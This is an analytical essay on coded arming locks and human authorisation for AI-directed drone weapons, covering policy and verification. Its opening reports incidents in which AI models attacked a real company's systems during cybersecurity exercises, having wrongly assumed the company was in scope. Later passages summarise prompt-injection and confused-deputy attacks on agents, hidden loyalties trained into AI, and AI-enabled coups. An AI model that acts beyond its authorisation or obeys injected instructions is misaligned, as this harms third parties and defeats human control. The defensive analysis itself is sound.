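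Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

These models were doing cybersecurity exercises, not choosing targets for weapons. Anthropic found no attempt to hide the attacks, and a search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. But an army could easily create the same confusion between an exercise and a real operation. CSIS wants military training to include coordinating software from the first day, so the same program would direct both simulated and real attacks.

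An arming lock could help a great deal here if the army issued separate keys for exercises and loaded only operational keys into live weapons. A token signed during an exercise would then fail the lock's check, even if the program had treated the exercise as a battle. Someone could still load the wrong keys, a mistake much like the configuration error behind Anthropic's incidents.

A token also has to specify the limits of what it authorizes. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the models could attack. If a token listed the permitted targets by coordinates, a matching name alone would not open the lock.

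### Better evidence that a person decided

If only people hold signing keys, and keep them on devices that the coordinating software cannot control, the software cannot sign an order by itself. The device could receive a draft order through a cable or by scanning a code on a screen, and sign it only when an officer pressed a physical button. The device's software would have to be updated separately, because an AI system that could update the device could also make it sign.

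A separate device does little good if the officer still has to trust the main screen. The device should decode the token itself and show the result on its own small display. It might show "12 munitions, all trucks, radius 3 km, until 14:40" next to a map stored in the device. An officer who had approved 300 meters would have a good chance of noticing the error. A token is short enough to fit on a small screen, but officers would have to read it every time.

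The small screen cannot show whether the truck is military. To judge that, the officer needs evidence that has not passed through the same software, such as video sent directly from a drone. The sequence in which people see the evidence may also matter. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. People may behave differently, but an army could test whether officers catch more mistakes when they see the video before the recommendation.

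The device could also store a fingerprint of everything on the officer's screen at the time of signing. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If false information on the screen leads an officer to sign, investigators will need to know what the screen showed, or they may use the signature to blame the wrong person.

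A device could limit the rate of approvals by refusing to sign more than one attack every three minutes. Approving 1,000 targets would then take 50 hours, or one eight-hour shift for seven officers, which is a small burden for a large army. If each target needed an hour of review, the same shift would take 125 officers. That is a larger burden, but still far fewer people than the 2,000 in the 2003 team.

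The limit has to count weapons instead of signatures, since one token can release twelve munitions. It would also be dangerous for air defense, where several missiles may arrive within a minute. And it can slow an officer down without making them think, because they could approve a target in five seconds and then wait out the rest of the three minutes.

Testers could measure attention better by mixing false recommendations with the real ones, such as a recommendation to attack a truck they know is civilian. If an officer rejected 50 out of 50 false recommendations, the army could be fairly confident that the officer would approve fewer than about 6 percent of similar ones. The signing device would have to use an exercise key for these tests so that a wrong approval could not arm a weapon.

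### Enforcement outside the model

An arming lock enforces its limits outside the AI model, and recent research on software agents supports this approach. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker fully controls what a model writes, for example by hiding instructions in a document that the model reads. All four of their attacks succeeded against a typical setup in which the model itself decides whether an action is permitted.

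They then placed a separate program, called a broker, between the agents and their tools. It checks every action against a token, and an agent that delegates a task can pass on only part of its own authority. The broker blocked all four attacks and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token worked if the thief could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked agent could carry out an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 in the typical setup. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product.

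One of the attacks exploited a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program that is tricked into misusing its genuine authority. An enemy might do this to an AI targeting system by feeding it false civilian reports. The broker can stop the system from exceeding its limits, but if the system may attack any truck in the valley, a false report could lead it to attack a bread truck within those limits. Narrower limits reduce the damage but also make the system less useful.

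Limits may also need to shrink when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) ties an agent's authority to evidence that the agent works in current conditions, and numbers each version of that authority. In one example, a trading program gets approval for an order under version 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit under version 42, so the final checkpoint rejects the order.

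An army could do the same with software tested only in clear weather. When fog arrived, headquarters would issue a new version number, and the locks would reject tokens signed under the old one. This would block approvals that nobody had cancelled but no longer had good evidence behind them. Shajari tested the scheme only in simulated trading. A drone without a radio link would not receive the new number.

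Withdrawing an AI system's authority is also harder than switching the system off, because the system may already have passed work to other programs or left it in a queue (Zhu and Wang, 2026, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*). In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in three runs that cancelled a task or ended its authority but put no barrier at the point of action. A barrier there blocked the action in two other runs.

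On a weapon, the lock is the barrier, but it works only if it receives notice that headquarters has withdrawn the software's certificate. Tokens the software signed earlier may still be in a relay station or a drone's memory. Zhu and Wang's method reports "indeterminate" when it lacks evidence that everything has stopped. Headquarters should likewise treat a silent drone's status as indeterminate and assume it may attack until its last token expires.

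### Coups and control of the keys

AI systems might misuse or misunderstand the authority people give them, but people might also use obedient AI systems to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that would-be dictators have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems and robots could replace most of these people, a small group could attempt a coup without persuading them.

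Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could openly build AI forces loyal to themselves. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into AI systems that an army then adopted. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI systems exceptionally good at tasks such as planning and hacking.

Current drone forces still depend on many people, and a typical strike by one small drone takes several. But CSIS wants software to reduce that number, and the 20-person targeting team shows how quickly some jobs can disappear. The argument therefore seems plausible for a future army, though it is not evidence that a coup by drone is possible today.

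Locks would hinder a coup that began in the lower ranks. If a colonel seized a depot with 1,000 drones, the drones would not arm without tokens from headquarters. Targeting software with a hidden loyalty would also be unable to arm the drones without tokens, as long as it could not access the lock's separate circuit and keys.

Locks could make a coup from the top harder to resist. A president or general who controlled the headquarters key could keep arming loyal units while withholding tokens from everyone else. Soldiers who opposed the coup might find that the weapons they already had stopped working within hours, whereas without locks they could at least still use them.

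An AI system that controlled the key server would be in the same position. Without locks, a plotter might have to corrupt the software in many kinds of drone. With a shared lock system, the plotter could arm some units and disarm the rest from one place. CSIS argues that the government should own the coordinating software, partly so that a company's chief executive cannot withhold it. That would protect the state from the company, but a head of state could still use the software against the public.

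Dividing the keys among independent people helps guard against a coup, but requiring more of them to agree makes it easier to block a lawful order. Suppose five people hold keys and any two can release the weapons. If each has a 10 percent chance of joining a coup, and they decide independently, the chance that at least two will join is about 8 percent. Requiring four of the five reduces it to about one in 2,200. But then any two holders can also prevent the army from defending the country. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or refusing a lawful order, the weapons will stay locked about 8 percent of the times they are needed.

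The calculation fails if one leader appoints all five holders, because they are likely to act together. A country worried about coups would do better to have separate institutions choose them, perhaps including the legislature and the courts, at least for weapons used at home. Even then, five people would be a much smaller obstacle than the thousands of soldiers whose cooperation a coup needs today. Locks could restore only a small part of the protection against coups that a country loses when its army replaces those soldiers with machines.

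## Would governments require locks, and could others check?

No government appears to require a coded arming lock on autonomous weapons. American policy already calls for much of what a lock would do, but lets the manufacturer choose the method.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, permits autonomous weapons. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean manual control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An officer can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then finds its own target.

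Several other requirements resemble the functions of an arming lock.

| What the directive requires | How a manufacturer could comply without a lock | What a lock would add |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon completes attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions | A timer and a boundary in the targeting software | A separate circuit that keeps the warhead safe outside those limits |
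| If it cannot, it stops the attack or asks an operator | Software that breaks off and sends a query | No arming until a valid token arrives |
| Trained operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off | A menu on the operator's screen | A code that only a keyholder can produce |
| Anti-tamper features and cybersecurity match the danger of interference | Encrypted radio and a sealed case | A safe warhead even if an intruder controls the targeting software |

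A weapon could therefore meet the directive's limits on time and place with a few lines of code in the same program that selects its targets. Three senior officials must still approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They could require a lock for a particular weapon and reject one whose limits depended on software alone.

Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. A lock would be too slow for most of these weapons anyway. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must send Congress an unclassified notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

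A strict lock might have trouble passing review under the directive if it often kept drones from attacking when jammed. The directive's definition of failure calls for reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", but this does not mean accepting a weapon that never attacks.

The 2012 version also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Those on uncrewed platforms had to be designed not to choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 text omits this rule. The practical effect is probably small, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and normally need senior approval. But officials can choose to grant that approval, whereas the old rule set a fixed limit on the design.

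Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. A lock requirement would address only part of that criticism, because it would not affect the choice of target.

### Revising the American rules

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on military AI, ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days of June 5, 2026, which was September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, though it may have written one. The defense secretary has to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but does not have to tell the public.

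A revision that required locks would go against the department's stated priorities. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Reorganizing the drone forces might make locks easier to introduce. Hegseth plans to put the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to nominate the headquarters' commander by January 7. A single headquarters could require every drone to accept the same lock module and key loader. However, its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive enemy weapons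 with cheap ones, and adding locks makes the cheap weapons more expensive.

Congress has come closer to writing such rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a section on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defense act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need:

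- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the military entered lock failures there, it would begin to collect evidence that neither supporters nor opponents of locks have. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which found the faults in the Spider munition, would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. However, the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

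These provisions would not require a lock. To meet the rule on ending an attack, a manufacturer could use an unprotected radio command that worked only while the radio link was up. The Arms Control Association also notes that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Part of the text came from Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot who wanted the law to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. One academic told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears that civilians would be killed with no clear human decision-maker. A signed token could help because it would at least identify whose key had authorized the attack.

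The fate of the provisions was still undecided in early December. The House passed its own defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the two chambers have to agree on one text. No final act appears to have passed, and in November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate bill by its number.

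A separate U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), comes much closer to describing a lock. It would limit each weapon's actions, targets, area and time, and the weapon could not widen those limits "without explicit human authorization". It would also revive the rule on lost links and extend it to autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon that lost contact could attack only targets, or classes of targets, that an authorized operator had already selected.

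An officer who selects "military trucks" before launch has arguably selected a class of targets in advance, so the link rule as worded could let a drone with no radio go on hunting trucks. The rule also sets no limit on how old the selection may be, so a lock with a 20-minute token would be stricter in that respect.

The bill's rule on responsibility might be too strict to follow in practice. It defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, and requires that person's review before the weapon attacks targets nobody has authorized. Read literally, that definition could mean a four-star general. If the lock accepted only that general's signature, a company in the field could wait hours for a token.

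Britain might also change its rules, as news of a review emerged in May 2026. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the American phrase about judgment, this lets an army decide whether a lock is necessary.

### The UN talks

Governments could add a rule on locks to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

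The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

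Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On the last night, supporters of a treaty offered weaker and weaker drafts, replacing "protocol" with "instrument" and dropping a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Early on November 21, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text, but describes Russia as the last holdout.

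Work on the document will continue until 2028. The expert group drafting it will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

The instrument could include a technical rule on locks, but only if Russia accepted it. Russia would have a strong reason to veto a rule that required operators to be able to cancel an attack, because it would ban Russia's later V2U drones, which have no radio receiver. Those drones could still meet a rule that required permission to expire at a set time.

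States that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty in another forum without Russia or the United States. It might set a common standard for locks, but it would not bind those two countries.

### Mines that switch themselves off

The same convention already requires a technical control on some weapons that wait for a target. Its protocol on mines, amended in 1996, applies the control to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over an area, and to those that soldiers lay by hand unless the minefield is marked, fenced and guarded.

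Each of these mines needs two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows up the mine after a set time. Self-deactivation is a backup that leaves the mine unable to work because an essential part, such as its battery, has run out. The protocol sets two limits:

- At most 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- At most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

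If self-destruction fails in 10 percent of cases, the backup can fail in at most one percent of those. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after a month, but no more than ten could still work after four months. People clearing the field would have to treat all 1,000 as live because they could not tell which ten still worked.

The protocol sets a failure rate and leaves the design to the manufacturer. A rule for drones could do the same, for example by requiring that no more than one in 1,000 be able to arm after its authorization expires. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a lock met this limit. They could run most of these trials on a bench with expired tokens and no explosives.

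A mine's timer is much simpler than an arming lock because it needs no keys or radio link and does not control who may use the mine. The closest equivalent on a drone would be a fixed expiry time that the crew could not extend.

Compliance is hard to judge. States could postpone the rules for up to nine years for mines they had already produced, and China, Pakistan and Russia did so. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultations, but no inspections. The protocol is still firmer than the Wassenaar members' promise on launch controls for missiles, which contains no failure rates.

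Counting failures is difficult even in a country that permits it. American forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, before the rules existed. In 2002 GAO reported that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait had found far more of these mines unexploded than expected from the Pentagon's test results. In most wars, investigators can count the mines left on the ground but do not know how many an army scattered, so they cannot calculate the failure rate.

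Many governments also decided that a timer was not enough. More than 160 states joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines entirely. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because of the threat from Russia, but the older protocol still binds them, so any mines they scatter must switch themselves off. A rule on locks could likewise remain as a minimum if a broader ban on autonomous weapons failed or lost members.

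### Checking a lock from outside

A government can require locks without knowing whether its rivals have them. Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons without waiting for a treaty, because he wanted control over those weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. An army might lock its drones for the same reason. Verification matters more when a lock puts its owner at a disadvantage, for example if its drones stay harmless under jamming while the enemy's keep attacking.

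Suppose two rivals agreed to let inspectors choose 50 drones at random from a depot of 10,000 and try to arm them without a token. If 500 of the drones had no working lock, the inspectors would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But the owner could keep unlocked drones elsewhere, or remove the locks after the inspectors left.

An inspector would also not learn from the test how the owner used the locks. A drone that does not arm without a token might normally receive tokens valid for a year. In the early 1970s, the code for a Minuteman missile was eight zeros, but an inspector who tested its code switches could have found them in perfect order without learning this.

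Most armies would refuse such inspections anyway, because inspectors checking the lock could also learn the weapon's radio frequencies and weaknesses. In wartime, the enemy can still examine weapons it captures. Ukrainian specialists who take captured drones apart, for example, could look for a separate lock circuit. Drones that explode as intended leave less to study, so the recovered ones may not represent the whole fleet.

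Anti-tamper protection makes this kind of check harder, because a chip that hides its contents from a thief also hides them from an enemy trying to confirm that the lock is genuine. A designer could partly avoid this problem by keeping the lock's program in memory that anyone can read but nobody can alter, and storing each flight's secret key elsewhere.

### Sealed records of human control

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking how armies use their weapons instead of inspecting the weapons. They wrote their working paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. An army would record the evidence that a person had controlled each attack, such as what the operator saw and the commands they gave. It would keep the record secret but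 give its hash to an international organization.

A hash is a short number calculated from a file, like the fingerprint of the class list described earlier. One common method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. Changing one pixel of a video produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The hash does not reveal the video's contents.

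Suppose a drone hits a bus and another government claims that no person chose the target. The army would have to give inspectors its record of the attack, and they would calculate its hash. If the result matched the hash the army had deposited, they would know that the army had not altered the record since depositing that hash. The army would have to reveal only this record and could keep the rest secret.

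The scheme would need very little data. An army that made 1,000 attacks a day would send 32,000 bytes of hashes, less than a small photograph.

A short record needs extra protection because a rival could guess its contents. The rival might already know everything in an authorization token except the exact second of signing and which of 1,000 officers signed it. That leaves only 3.6 million combinations within a given hour, and a computer could hash them in seconds to find the match. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating the hash.

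A matching hash would not prove that the original record was genuine. An army could stage a film of someone pressing a button and deposit the hash of that film. A deadline of an hour after the attack, instead of a month, would leave less time for this, but software can already generate false video quickly. Inspectors could compare the record with wreckage, satellite images and witnesses' phones, which an army would find much harder to fake consistently.

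The army might also try to hide an attack by not depositing a hash for it. The treaty would have to treat a missing hash as a violation, and investigators would still need to establish who launched the drone. That is difficult when both sides fly similar drones, or when one side repairs and reuses the other's.

Random checks could help with the attacks an army did report. If 20 of 1,000 reported attacks had no convincing evidence of a human decision, inspectors who could demand 50 records at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20.

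If a drone attacks after losing its link, the record would usually end when contact was lost. It could include the signed token and whatever the officer saw before signing. These could prove that the command was current, and would show that a person had authorized attacks on military trucks in a valley 25 minutes before the strike. The record would not show which truck the drone chose, because the drone's image of it would normally be destroyed with the drone, so it could not prove that anyone had judged the target.

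An arming lock would make the records more useful because the token has to exist before the warhead can arm. Without a lock, an army could launch a drone first and write the authorization afterward, as long as it met the deadline for the hash. Outsiders would still need evidence that the drone had a lock, so the records cannot completely replace physical examination.

### When the software changes

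Software updates weaken any check on the weapon itself. An army could pass an inspection and the next day install software that selects its own targets, with no visible change to the aircraft.

Governments have good reasons not to forbid such updates. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the U.S. Department of Defense requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The same ability lets an army quickly remove a restriction. The department's directive requires new tests after changes, and a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms or targets differ substantially from those already approved, but rivals cannot observe these internal procedures.

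An army could deposit the hash of every software version it used. If an enemy later captured a drone and managed to read its memory, the treaty organization could check whether that version was on the list. A match would show that the army had declared the software, but not what the software did. A declared version could contain an autonomous mode that the army switched on during a war. To rule that out, inspectors would need to study the program itself, including how it recognizes targets, which few armies would reveal.

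The lock's own program would be much easier to check because it is short and rarely changes. The lock's security should depend on keeping the keys secret, not the program, so a group of states could publish one design and all use it. Anyone who captured a drone could then compare its lock with the published design and check whether any wiring bypasses it.

Publication would also let enemies search the program for flaws, and one flaw could affect every army that used it. Public reviewers might find such a flaw before an enemy did. The published program would not reveal how long an army's tokens lasted or who held its keys, so rivals would have to learn that from the records.
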